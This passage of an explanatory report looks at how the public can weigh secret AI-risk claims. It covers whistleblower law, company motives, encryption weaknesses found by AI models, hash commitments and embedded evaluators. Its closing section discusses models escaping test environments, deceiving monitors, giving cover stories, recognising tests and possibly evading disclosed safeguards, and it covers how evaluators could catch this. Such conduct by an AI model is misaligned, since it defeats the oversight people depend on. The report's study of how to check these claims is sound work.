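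Some agreements have restricted opinions too. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign. After the report, OpenAI dropped the requirement and released former employees from it.

US law sometimes overrides confidentiality agreements. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, a person may reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, also forbids companies to use confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to it. An employee could therefore go to the commission if a company misled investors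 about the safety of its models.

These rules do little to protect an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but doesn't suspect the company of breaking the law. In an open letter in June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies argued that ordinary whistleblower protection focuses on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated.

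California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, fills part of the gap. It protects employees who have reasonable cause to believe that their company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is roughly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Employees may report the danger to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal reporting channel.

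The protection applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models might not qualify. It also does not cover telling journalists or the public. California exempts the employees' reports from its public-records law, so a warning could reach the attorney general and remain secret.

The European Union gives more protection to people who go public. Since August 2026 its whistleblower rules have applied to breaches of the AI Act. They can protect an employee who tells the public if the authorities failed to act on an earlier report, or if there was good reason to think the breach posed an imminent danger to the public interest. As in most US law, the employee must be reporting a suspected breach.

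Classified information has much stricter rules. Someone with a security clearance who gives a classified test result to a reporter may be committing a crime, even if the result shows a serious danger. They can lawfully report it to inspectors general, who investigate wrongdoing inside agencies, or to the congressional intelligence committees.

These laws help explain why so much of what the public hears comes from unnamed people who provide no documents. Their anonymity is therefore weak evidence that they are exaggerating. But anonymity also protects people who are exaggerating, since nobody can hold them accountable for what they said.

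### Do AI companies gain from alarm?

Many critics suspect that AI companies warn about their products because the warnings are good for business. When Coxon's post appeared, Anthropic and OpenAI were preparing to sell shares to the public, and the midterm elections were two months away. The Associated Press story carried by ABC News in September reported that the companies saw the post as an opportunity to highlight their safety work and present themselves as cautious leaders.

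Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, thought the warnings were meant to please investors. He also said large companies could use safety to build a "moat" against smaller competitors. If investors and chip suppliers see the largest developers as the safest choice, smaller ones will find it harder to get money and computing power. "It's genius and they're all going to make a lot of money," Rolfes said in the Hürriyet Daily News version of *Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (2026).

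Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, objected that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms such as military AI, which she said people already use to kill. Companies may be more comfortable discussing a hypothetical catastrophe than data centres, surveillance or break-ins by their own agents. Shoker's argument does not depend on the extreme warnings being false.

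A different criticism came on November 18 in a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit behind the 2023 extinction statement. According to The Next Web, the new statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its commitments to pause on its own if necessary. More than 1,000 people signed the statement within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark.

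The organisers of this statement think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it. If they are right, people should take the companies' warnings seriously but distrust their promises to handle the danger. Rolfes suspects the companies of using the danger to sell shares, which would be a reason to discount their warnings. The signers had different views of the danger, since they ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster.

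Self-interest can't explain everything the companies have said. Amodei and Altman signed the extinction statement more than three years before the planned share sales, and Anthropic says it has called for regulation for several years. Warnings can also cost the companies money. Officials who believed Anthropic's models were dangerous took two of them off the market in June, and customers may avoid a product whose maker calls it a threat.

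Companies also have motives to play down danger, such as avoiding lawsuits and stricter laws, and not alarming customers. Several employees told Mills they feared that executives would choose profit over safety. If they are right, a company's public warnings could understate what its staff believe, much as tobacco companies understated the harm from smoking.

### Warnings that cost something

A warning is more convincing when the person giving it has something to lose. Coxon gave up a job and a stake in a company that was about to sell shares. Few people would do that for a claim they thought was false, so the sacrifice is good evidence that he was sincere. It is much weaker evidence that he was right, because people also make sacrifices for mistaken beliefs.

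Other warnings come from people who own no part of an AI company, so the hope of a higher share price would not explain them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the dangers of AI, and Yoshua Bengio is a university professor. They may still gain attention or influence, and organisations that campaign about AI risk depend on donors who are worried about it.

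Outsiders who don't depend on AI companies rarely see the companies' unreleased models. Ajeya Cotra, who investigated the Hugging Face break-in and then briefed senators, had some independence and some access. More often, the public has to rely on either insiders with a stake or outsiders with less information.

On November 30, Anthropic announced another sacrifice that the public could judge. Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, and alignment means making a model act as its developers intend. He said no incident had prompted the delay. A spokesperson had mentioned pretraining delays to Mills the week before.

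The AI Futures Project, the nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or roughly one day for every two to three weeks of delay. Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic is continuing its smaller-scale research, which it can use in the later training run, and rival companies can continue as before.

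The best measure of Anthropic's sincerity is how much the company lost by delaying, which outsiders can't easily estimate. The loss could be large even if the benefit to the world was small, because a rival could release a better model during those six weeks. But Anthropic can use its chips for other work while it waits, and continued research reduces both the company's loss and the benefit to the world. Outsiders also can't rule out that it would have started late anyway for technical reasons.

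Amodei announced a potentially more expensive step at the same time, a pause in the general release of new frontier models until Anthropic's filters against misuse improve. Anthropic can't sell models it doesn't release, so a longer pause will cost it more. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better capabilities, a delay it described as an experiment.

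Critics can fairly ask why a company that fears human extinction would wait only six weeks. Amodei could answer that a longer delay by one company would mostly let its rivals pass it. Both a sincerely alarmed company and one that cared only about winning could give that answer. The delay is therefore modest evidence of concern about security and alignment, and very weak evidence about how likely extinction is.

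### Does the public trust companies and governments on AI?

Americans were sceptical of how both companies and government would handle AI before the events of 2026. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 US adults in August 2024 and published the results in April 2025. It found that 59% had little or no confidence that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 62% had little or no confidence that the government would regulate it effectively. Pew also surveyed about 1,000 AI experts, of whom 55% lacked confidence in the companies and 53% in the government.

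Many people worry about AI even though trust is low. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, while 8% said too slowly. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, cited by Our World in Data, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

These polls asked different questions at different times, so they can't show whether the same people both distrust AI companies and accept their warnings. Holding both views would be reasonable, since someone can believe a company's warning that its product is dangerous and, for that reason, not trust the company with it. The polls also don't show how many people are concerned because of claims about secret evidence.

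### What makes a warning more credible?

Intelligence analysts often grade a source and its information separately. In one common system, a letter rates how reliable the source is and a number rates how likely the claim is to be true, so a possibly true report from a completely reliable source gets "A3". *The effect of source reliability and information credibility* (Kelly, Budescu and colleagues, 2025) varied the two ratings separately and asked 74 analysts and 175 non-experts to judge how accurate and useful the information was. Separate grades are useful for AI warnings, where much of the argument is about people's motives, because an honest engineer can misread a test and a company that wants publicity can accurately report a real one.

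A warning is more credible if the source saw the evidence directly and describes it in enough detail to be proved wrong. "The model broke out of its test environment twice last month" is more credible than "the models are hard to control", because company records could contradict it. A warning is also more credible if someone with the same evidence has a reason to object. Anthropic risked being contradicted in June when it named eight models that it said could match Amazon's finding about Fable 5. An anonymous source who describes an unnamed model runs much less risk of being contradicted.

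Several sources are much better than one only if they learned of the danger separately. Mills's two dozen sources make it unlikely that one person invented the story, but colleagues who attend the same meetings and read the same internal messages can share a mistake. A warning is also more credible when it includes the doubts of people who have seen the evidence. The public case on Iraq included too few of these doubts. Mills's account does better because it reports that insiders disagree about whether the problem can be fixed.

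The December announcement about encryption has many of these strengths, although Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have not named the affected algorithms. The two companies are competitors and said they had found weaknesses separately. Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed the discovery. Both companies also brought forward their own move to newer encryption, and they limited their claim by saying there was no immediate threat to the public.

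Warnings of extinction are harder to assess because they are forecasts. A secret test could show that a model deceives its monitors today, but whether that leads to extinction also depends on several other questions, including how fast models improve and whether anyone can stop them. People can examine most of those questions in public. A forecaster can also make a warning easier to judge by naming something that should happen sooner, as Amodei did in September when he said a swarm of AI agents could take over the internet within 6 to 12 months. If nothing like that has happened by September 2027, his forecast will look worse, unless he can show that new precautions prevented it.

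## How can a claim be checked while its evidence stays secret?

The encryption weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced on December 5, 2026, are a good test case because almost everything about them except their existence is secret. In a joint statement on Anthropic's website, the companies wrote that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models (Anthropic, 2026). They are withholding their methods, the names of the affected algorithms, and the exact dates of the discoveries.

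Much online encryption depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set and extremely hard to solve. One common method, RSA, relies on the difficulty of finding two prime numbers from their very large product. Another relies on a problem involving elliptic curves. A powerful enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so NIST has issued newer "post-quantum" standards based on different mathematics. The companies say the weaknesses they found don't affect those standards.

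### What officials disclosed

The companies told the US government first. On December 2, the NSA, CISA and the national cyber director's office announced that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use. The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat" to that cryptography. The NSA's separate advice for the most sensitive US networks was more urgent. The agency called the discoveries, together with existing concerns about quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, as quoted in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026).

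Because the NSA's warning lacked detail, many people assumed it was about papers Anthropic had published on November 30, which described possible weaknesses in the newer, post-quantum methods. Outside cryptographers found those papers interesting but not a threat to anything in use. NIST added to the confusion on December 3 by declaring its confidence in the post-quantum standards. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, points out that this assurance seems to concern the published papers, not the secret findings (Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*).

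### What could outsiders weigh?

Anthropic and OpenAI compete, and each says it found weaknesses independently. If one company had misread its results, the other would have had little reason to repeat the mistake. But the companies don't say whether they found the same ones. If they found different weaknesses, neither discovery confirms the other, although both would show that AI models can now do this kind of work. Both companies also discussed with the government what to disclose, so their joint statement is less independent than the discoveries may have been.

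Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the clearest confirmation. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). The NCSC had learned of it from the United States through classified channels. The source matters less than it would for a spy's report, because a mathematician can check an argument without trusting whoever supplied it. But Whitehouse did not say how the NCSC had checked the discovery, so its own experts may have worked through the mathematics or relied on an American assessment.

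It is harder to establish that the discovery is new than that it is valid. Soghoian asks whether the NSA, which breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, already knew of the weaknesses. A British official can confirm that a method works and that his own agency hadn't seen it before, but he may not know everything the NSA has found.

The NSA's advice is good evidence that officials took the discovery seriously. Edoardo Persichetti, a cryptography researcher at Florida Atlantic University, told Newsweek that such a warning was "quite rare" (Paoletto, in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat*). But the agency had other reasons to press for the switch. Trump had signed an order in June to speed it up, and Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, notes that a January 1 deadline for these networks was already approaching.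 The advice might have been only a reminder, but the NSA explicitly mentioned the companies' discoveries.

Anthropic and OpenAI have also sped up their own move to post-quantum encryption. They had planned to finish in several years and now aim for the first half of 2027, with critical systems done sooner. Rushing such a change is expensive and can cause outages, so the companies probably believe their own warning. Outsiders will be able to check part of the move, because anyone who connects to a public website can see which encryption it uses, but the companies' internal systems are harder to observe. The new timetable suggests that they don't expect an attack within weeks.

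Together, these clues make it very likely that a weakness exists, but they are much weaker evidence of how serious it is. CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026) reports that neither the companies nor the government have disclosed whether the findings only weaken the mathematical assumptions behind the affected standards or defeat them completely. The best public evidence on severity is that the NCSC then kept its existing timetable, under which British organisations should move their highest-priority systems by the end of 2030.

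### How bad is "broken"?

Outsiders tried to work out what the discovery was. In its guidance, the NSA told operators to remove several encryption methods, including some that protect ordinary websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, compared the methods the NSA flagged with those it treated more leniently and inferred that the discovery was probably an attack on 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that a reliable source had told him that one such curve, P-256, was broken, but added that cryptographers use "broken" differently from most people.

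The best publicly known attacks on a well-chosen 256-bit elliptic curve take roughly 2<sup>128</sup> steps. A machine that performed a billion billion steps per second would need about 11 trillion years. The table uses invented results to show how widely the effect of a better attack could vary.

| Steps the attack needs | Time on the same machine |
|---|---|
| 2<sup>128</sup> | 11 trillion years |
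| 2<sup>100</sup> | 40,000 years |
| 2<sup>80</sup> | 14 days |

Cryptographers could call the curve broken in both the second and third rows, but only the third would endanger anyone's messages soon. A finding like the one in the second row would fit the descriptions "valid" and "no immediate threat," but it would still be alarming because attacks tend to improve.

A company could prove that it had completely broken a signature scheme without revealing its method. An outsider would create a new key, publish the public half and choose a message. If the company could then forge a signature on that message, anyone could quickly verify the forgery. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) includes an attack that is easy to check in this way. It weakened HAWK, a proposed signature scheme that no live product was yet using. The cryptographer Matthew Green explains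 in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the attack recovers keys for a weaker version of HAWK within hours, so the company can send the code.

Green adds that partial improvements, such as Anthropic's other July result on the AES cipher, are much harder to verify. Nobody can demonstrate an attack that takes 40,000 years. A computer can check a formal proof that the attack would work, but a human expert still has to check that it proves the right statement. Showing the proof would also reveal the method. With a technique called a zero-knowledge proof, researchers could in principle convince a reader that a valid proof exists without disclosing it, but producing one for a long, complicated argument could take a great deal of computation.

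### The reported request to pause

Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser helped invent zero-knowledge proofs in the 1980s. On December 4 she argued in Fortune for disclosing cryptographic weaknesses carefully but against slowing the research that finds them, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her the next day.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked two companies to pause their cryptography research. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Geo News, cites two unnamed people who said that Google had paused too. They also said the NSA was considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive work and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters couldn't establish whether the rules would be binding. *NSA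 says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026) reports that the NSA pushed back on the reports on December 8 and said it was not slowing AI. The two companies' joint statement mentions restricted access and tighter security, but no pause.

If the reports are right, the pause is further evidence that officials think the findings matter. One source said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, which would mean the NSA was worried at least a month before it warned the public. But the request would not show whether the agency mainly wanted to protect Americans or to keep a useful attack for itself.

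The December findings partly support Goldwasser's argument. If two companies can find such weaknesses separately within months, a third laboratory may find them too. One of Reuters' sources said that some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones, and that the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. Still, even a short delay would help defenders if they used it to replace vulnerable systems. Sam Altman, whose company would bear some of the burden, said the government was right to decide how such work is done and who sees the results.

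The proposed rules would also make future claims harder to check. A clearance requirement would exclude many of the world's best cryptographers, and one source said some non-American researchers could lose access to their own work. Soghoian wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them talk. As he understands it, those who already know the details have had to promise secrecy.

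### Review by another government

A review by another government is most useful when that government's experts receive the evidence itself, repeat the work and are free to disagree in public. UK AISI came close to this when it ran its own tests on Mythos Preview and published the scores. Such a review can catch errors and exaggeration, and one country's officials cannot easily control it.

The main weakness of review by close allies is that they share sources and assumptions. Before the 2003 invasion, British intelligence also believed that Iraq had banned weapons, so Britain's agreement with the United States was less reassuring than it seemed. An ally that depends on the United States for access may also hesitate to contradict it. A government with opposing interests would examine the claim more critically, but officials would be least willing to show it a secret attack.

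### Legislators and classified annexes

A member of Congress who has seen the classified evidence can confirm that it exists, ask why officials reached their conclusion and warn the public if the official account is misleading. Members, unlike their aides, don't need security clearances, because their office entitles them to see classified material. In practice, though, the executive branch and the committees control much of the access.

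In 2011, Senator Ron Wyden warned that Americans would be stunned and angry to learn how the government had secretly interpreted the Patriot Act, a surveillance law, but he couldn't say what the interpretation was. Two years later, Edward Snowden's leaks showed that the NSA had been using the law to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk. Wyden's warning was accurate, but few people could act on it without the details.

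Legislators may also not read the evidence they are allowed to see. Before the Iraq war, senators could read the full classified assessment of Iraq's weapons, including the dissenting views, but the Washington Post later reported that no more than six had read beyond its five-page summary. Few members could judge an attack on elliptic-curve cryptography even if they read every page, and secrecy rules make it hard to ask an outside expert. A committee could partly solve this by hiring cryptographers with security clearances.

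A report can give the public its conclusion in an unclassified summary and give cleared readers the evidence in a classified annex. Five senators requested this format for the review framework in August. Officials who sign the summary risk being contradicted by anyone who has read both parts. The summary can still mislead by omission, as the public version of the Iraq assessment did by leaving out many of the caveats.

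The December 2 announcement was a summary with very little detail. Officials could have added whether the attack needs a quantum computer, roughly how much it reduces an attacker's work, and whether any agency disagreed about the danger. Each extra fact would also have helped a rival looking for the same weakness. But Valsorda's analysis shows that officials had already given away a good deal, so the additional help might have been small.

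### Evaluators inside the companies

Governments and legislators still depend on companies to report their own findings. An outside evaluator with access to a company's internal systems can find things that nobody has reported. On October 15 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

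OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes its own conclusions. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Evaluators previously had much less access than this. In an earlier project described by Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic gave METR existing internal documents about the risk of sabotage by its models and answered METR's questions. An evaluator who works from documents can only test whether the company's reasoning is coherent. Employee-like access also lets an evaluator look for documents the company didn't offer, talk to staff and sometimes repeat a test. Expecting an inspection may also improve behaviour. Charnock and colleagues cite research finding that employees tend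 to perform better when they expect an audit.

Anthropic compared the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison makes the arrangement sound stronger than it is, because bank examiners have legal authority and a bank can't remove them. An AI company can let an agreement lapse after an unwelcome report, and evaluators who want to keep their access may soften their criticism. Six people also can't follow everything that happens in a large company.

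A company could also use a "narrow" redaction to remove the one number that makes a result alarming. The evaluator can reduce this risk by stating publicly whether the redactions changed its conclusions, and by giving the full text to a regulator. OpenAI's right to ask for a delay is less worrying if the evaluator can refuse or if the delay has a fixed limit.

Bommasani and colleagues recommend "safe harbors", legal protection for outsiders who test models in good faith. This would help evaluators whom no company has invited, but they would still lack access to unreleased models.

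### Confidential filings

California's SB 53 requires large developers to send quarterly summaries of risk from internal use of their models to the state's emergency services office. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. The European Union also requires filings, and goes further by letting the Commission demand access to the model.

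A filing is a dated record of what a company told officials. If an accident later reveals that the company knew more, investigators can compare what it knew with what it reported. That gives a company a reason to be accurate even if no one reads the filing closely when it arrives.

An official who receives a filing doesn't necessarily check it, and SB 53 gives the state no general power to examine the models. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor the EU's code of practice specifies what companies should disclose about internal use, so one company might report how long its models work without supervision while another offers only general reassurances. They suggest that companies all report on the same list of facts, giving general answers to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted outsiders. For example, companies could report benchmark scores for their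 internal models after each major update or every 90 days, whichever comes first.

The December cryptography findings show another limit of these laws. A mathematical discovery that has harmed no one is probably not a "critical safety incident", so California may have had no right to hear about it.

### Disclosure after repair

Secrecy about an ordinary software flaw can end once users have installed the fix. Outsiders can then inspect the flaw and judge whether the original warning was fair. This works well if someone sets a deadline at the start, because otherwise the holder of the secret can keep finding reasons to wait.

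No one can repair a mathematical weakness, so defenders have to replace the affected algorithm everywhere, which could take years. Replacing it would not protect messages that adversaries had already copied, and the NSA warned in its December advice that they are already collecting encrypted messages to read later. If Anthropic and OpenAI published a practical attack in 2031, it might expose messages intercepted in 2026. The companies have not promised to publish their methods by any date.

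Disclosure can settle an argument even when it comes about 20 years late. In the 1970s the NSA helped IBM revise a cipher that became the US government's Data Encryption Standard, and critics suspected that the agency had planted a secret weakness. Around 1990 academics published a powerful new attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that the cipher resisted it surprisingly well. In 1994 Don Coppersmith of IBM revealed that the cipher's designers had known of the attack since 1974, strengthened the cipher against it and kept quiet at the NSA's request. The critics were wrong about the hidden weakness, although the cipher's key was too short, as they had also argued.

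### A fingerprint now, the document later

A company can prove today that it holds a particular document without showing it to anyone. It does this with a hash function, a public procedure that turns any file into a short string of characters, often called a fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file that matches it. The widely used function SHA-256 gives these results for a familiar typing exercise, with and without a full stop:

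| Text | First 16 of 64 characters |
|---|---|
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog | d7a8fbb307d78094 |
| The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog. | ef537f25c895bfa7 |

Suppose that on December 5, 2026, a company had written a ten-page description of its attack, calculated the file's SHA-256 fingerprint and printed all 64 characters in a newspaper. When it releases the file in 2031, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and compare it with the printed one. If the two match, the company had exactly that text in December 2026.

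The company should add a long random number to the file before calculating the fingerprint. Otherwise, an outsider could guess a short secret. If the file contained only the sentence "P-256 is broken", a rival could calculate the fingerprints of a thousand similar sentences in less than a second and look for a match. With the random number included, the rival would have to guess the number as well as the sentence.

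A fingerprint proves when a document existed and what it contained, but not that the contents are true. A company could also publish fingerprints of several contradictory documents and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right. To rule this out, it could number its fingerprints and promise to reveal every document. It could still break that promise, so the promise is more convincing if an independent party also holds copies of the documents.

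The joint statement of December 5 includes no fingerprint. Adding one would have taken almost no effort, and it would let historians check later whether the companies described their findings fairly. The public clues suggest that the cryptographic weakness involves elliptic curves, which SHA-256 does not use, so a SHA-256 fingerprint should still be reliable. A cautious company could publish fingerprints from two unrelated hash functions.

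### What works for loss of control?

The claim that humans are losing control of AI combines reports of past events, measurements of how models behave, and forecasts. Each needs a different kind of check, so no single check can settle the claim the way a mathematician's confirmation settles whether an attack on a cipher works.

| Claim | Useful check | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A model broke out of its test environment last month | Evaluators inspect the logs | The company may not have kept or supplied all of them |
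| A model deceives its monitors in 2% of tests | Evaluators repeat the tests on the same version | The model may notice that it is in a test |
| Managers knew about the problem before release | Investigators compare filings and fingerprinted memos | Someone must have made the record at the time |
| AI will escape human control within a few years | Forecasters name earlier events that the public can observe | Precautions may prevent those events |

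For claims about events and behaviour, embedded evaluators are the most promising of these methods because they can study the model directly, but they need enough access to do it properly. If a model deceives its monitors in 2% of runs, an evaluator who sees 50 independent runs has a 36% chance of finding no deception. With 300 runs, the chance falls to about 0.2%. A one-day visit might therefore lead to a reassuring report about a dangerous model. Even 300 runs without deception would prove little if the model behaved well only because it recognised the test.

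A second government could repeat the same tests, as Britain does with hacking tests, if the company gave it the right version of the model. A legislator could ask for the failure rate and the number of runs, which are easier to understand than the tests.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. It excludes deception in a test designed to provoke it. The "cover stories" that insiders described in November reportedly came from internal tests, so companies may not have had to report them as incidents.

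Disclosing a problem only after fixing it works poorly for loss-of-control risks, because developers can train a model to stop one kind of deception without knowing whether they have removed the cause or taught the model to hide it better. A fixed date, or the day the company retires the model, would be a clearer time to publish. Even then, some details may need to stay confidential. Charnock and colleagues warn that a full account of a company's safeguards could help a misaligned model evade them, and future models may well learn from whatever the company puts online.

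Fingerprints are useful for forecasts. Every January, a company could record its staff's predictions, such as the probability that one of its models will escape monitoring that year, and publish only the fingerprint. If it had to release the file twelve months later, outsiders could see whether its private expectations had matched its public warnings and how well its staff had predicted their own models' behavior.
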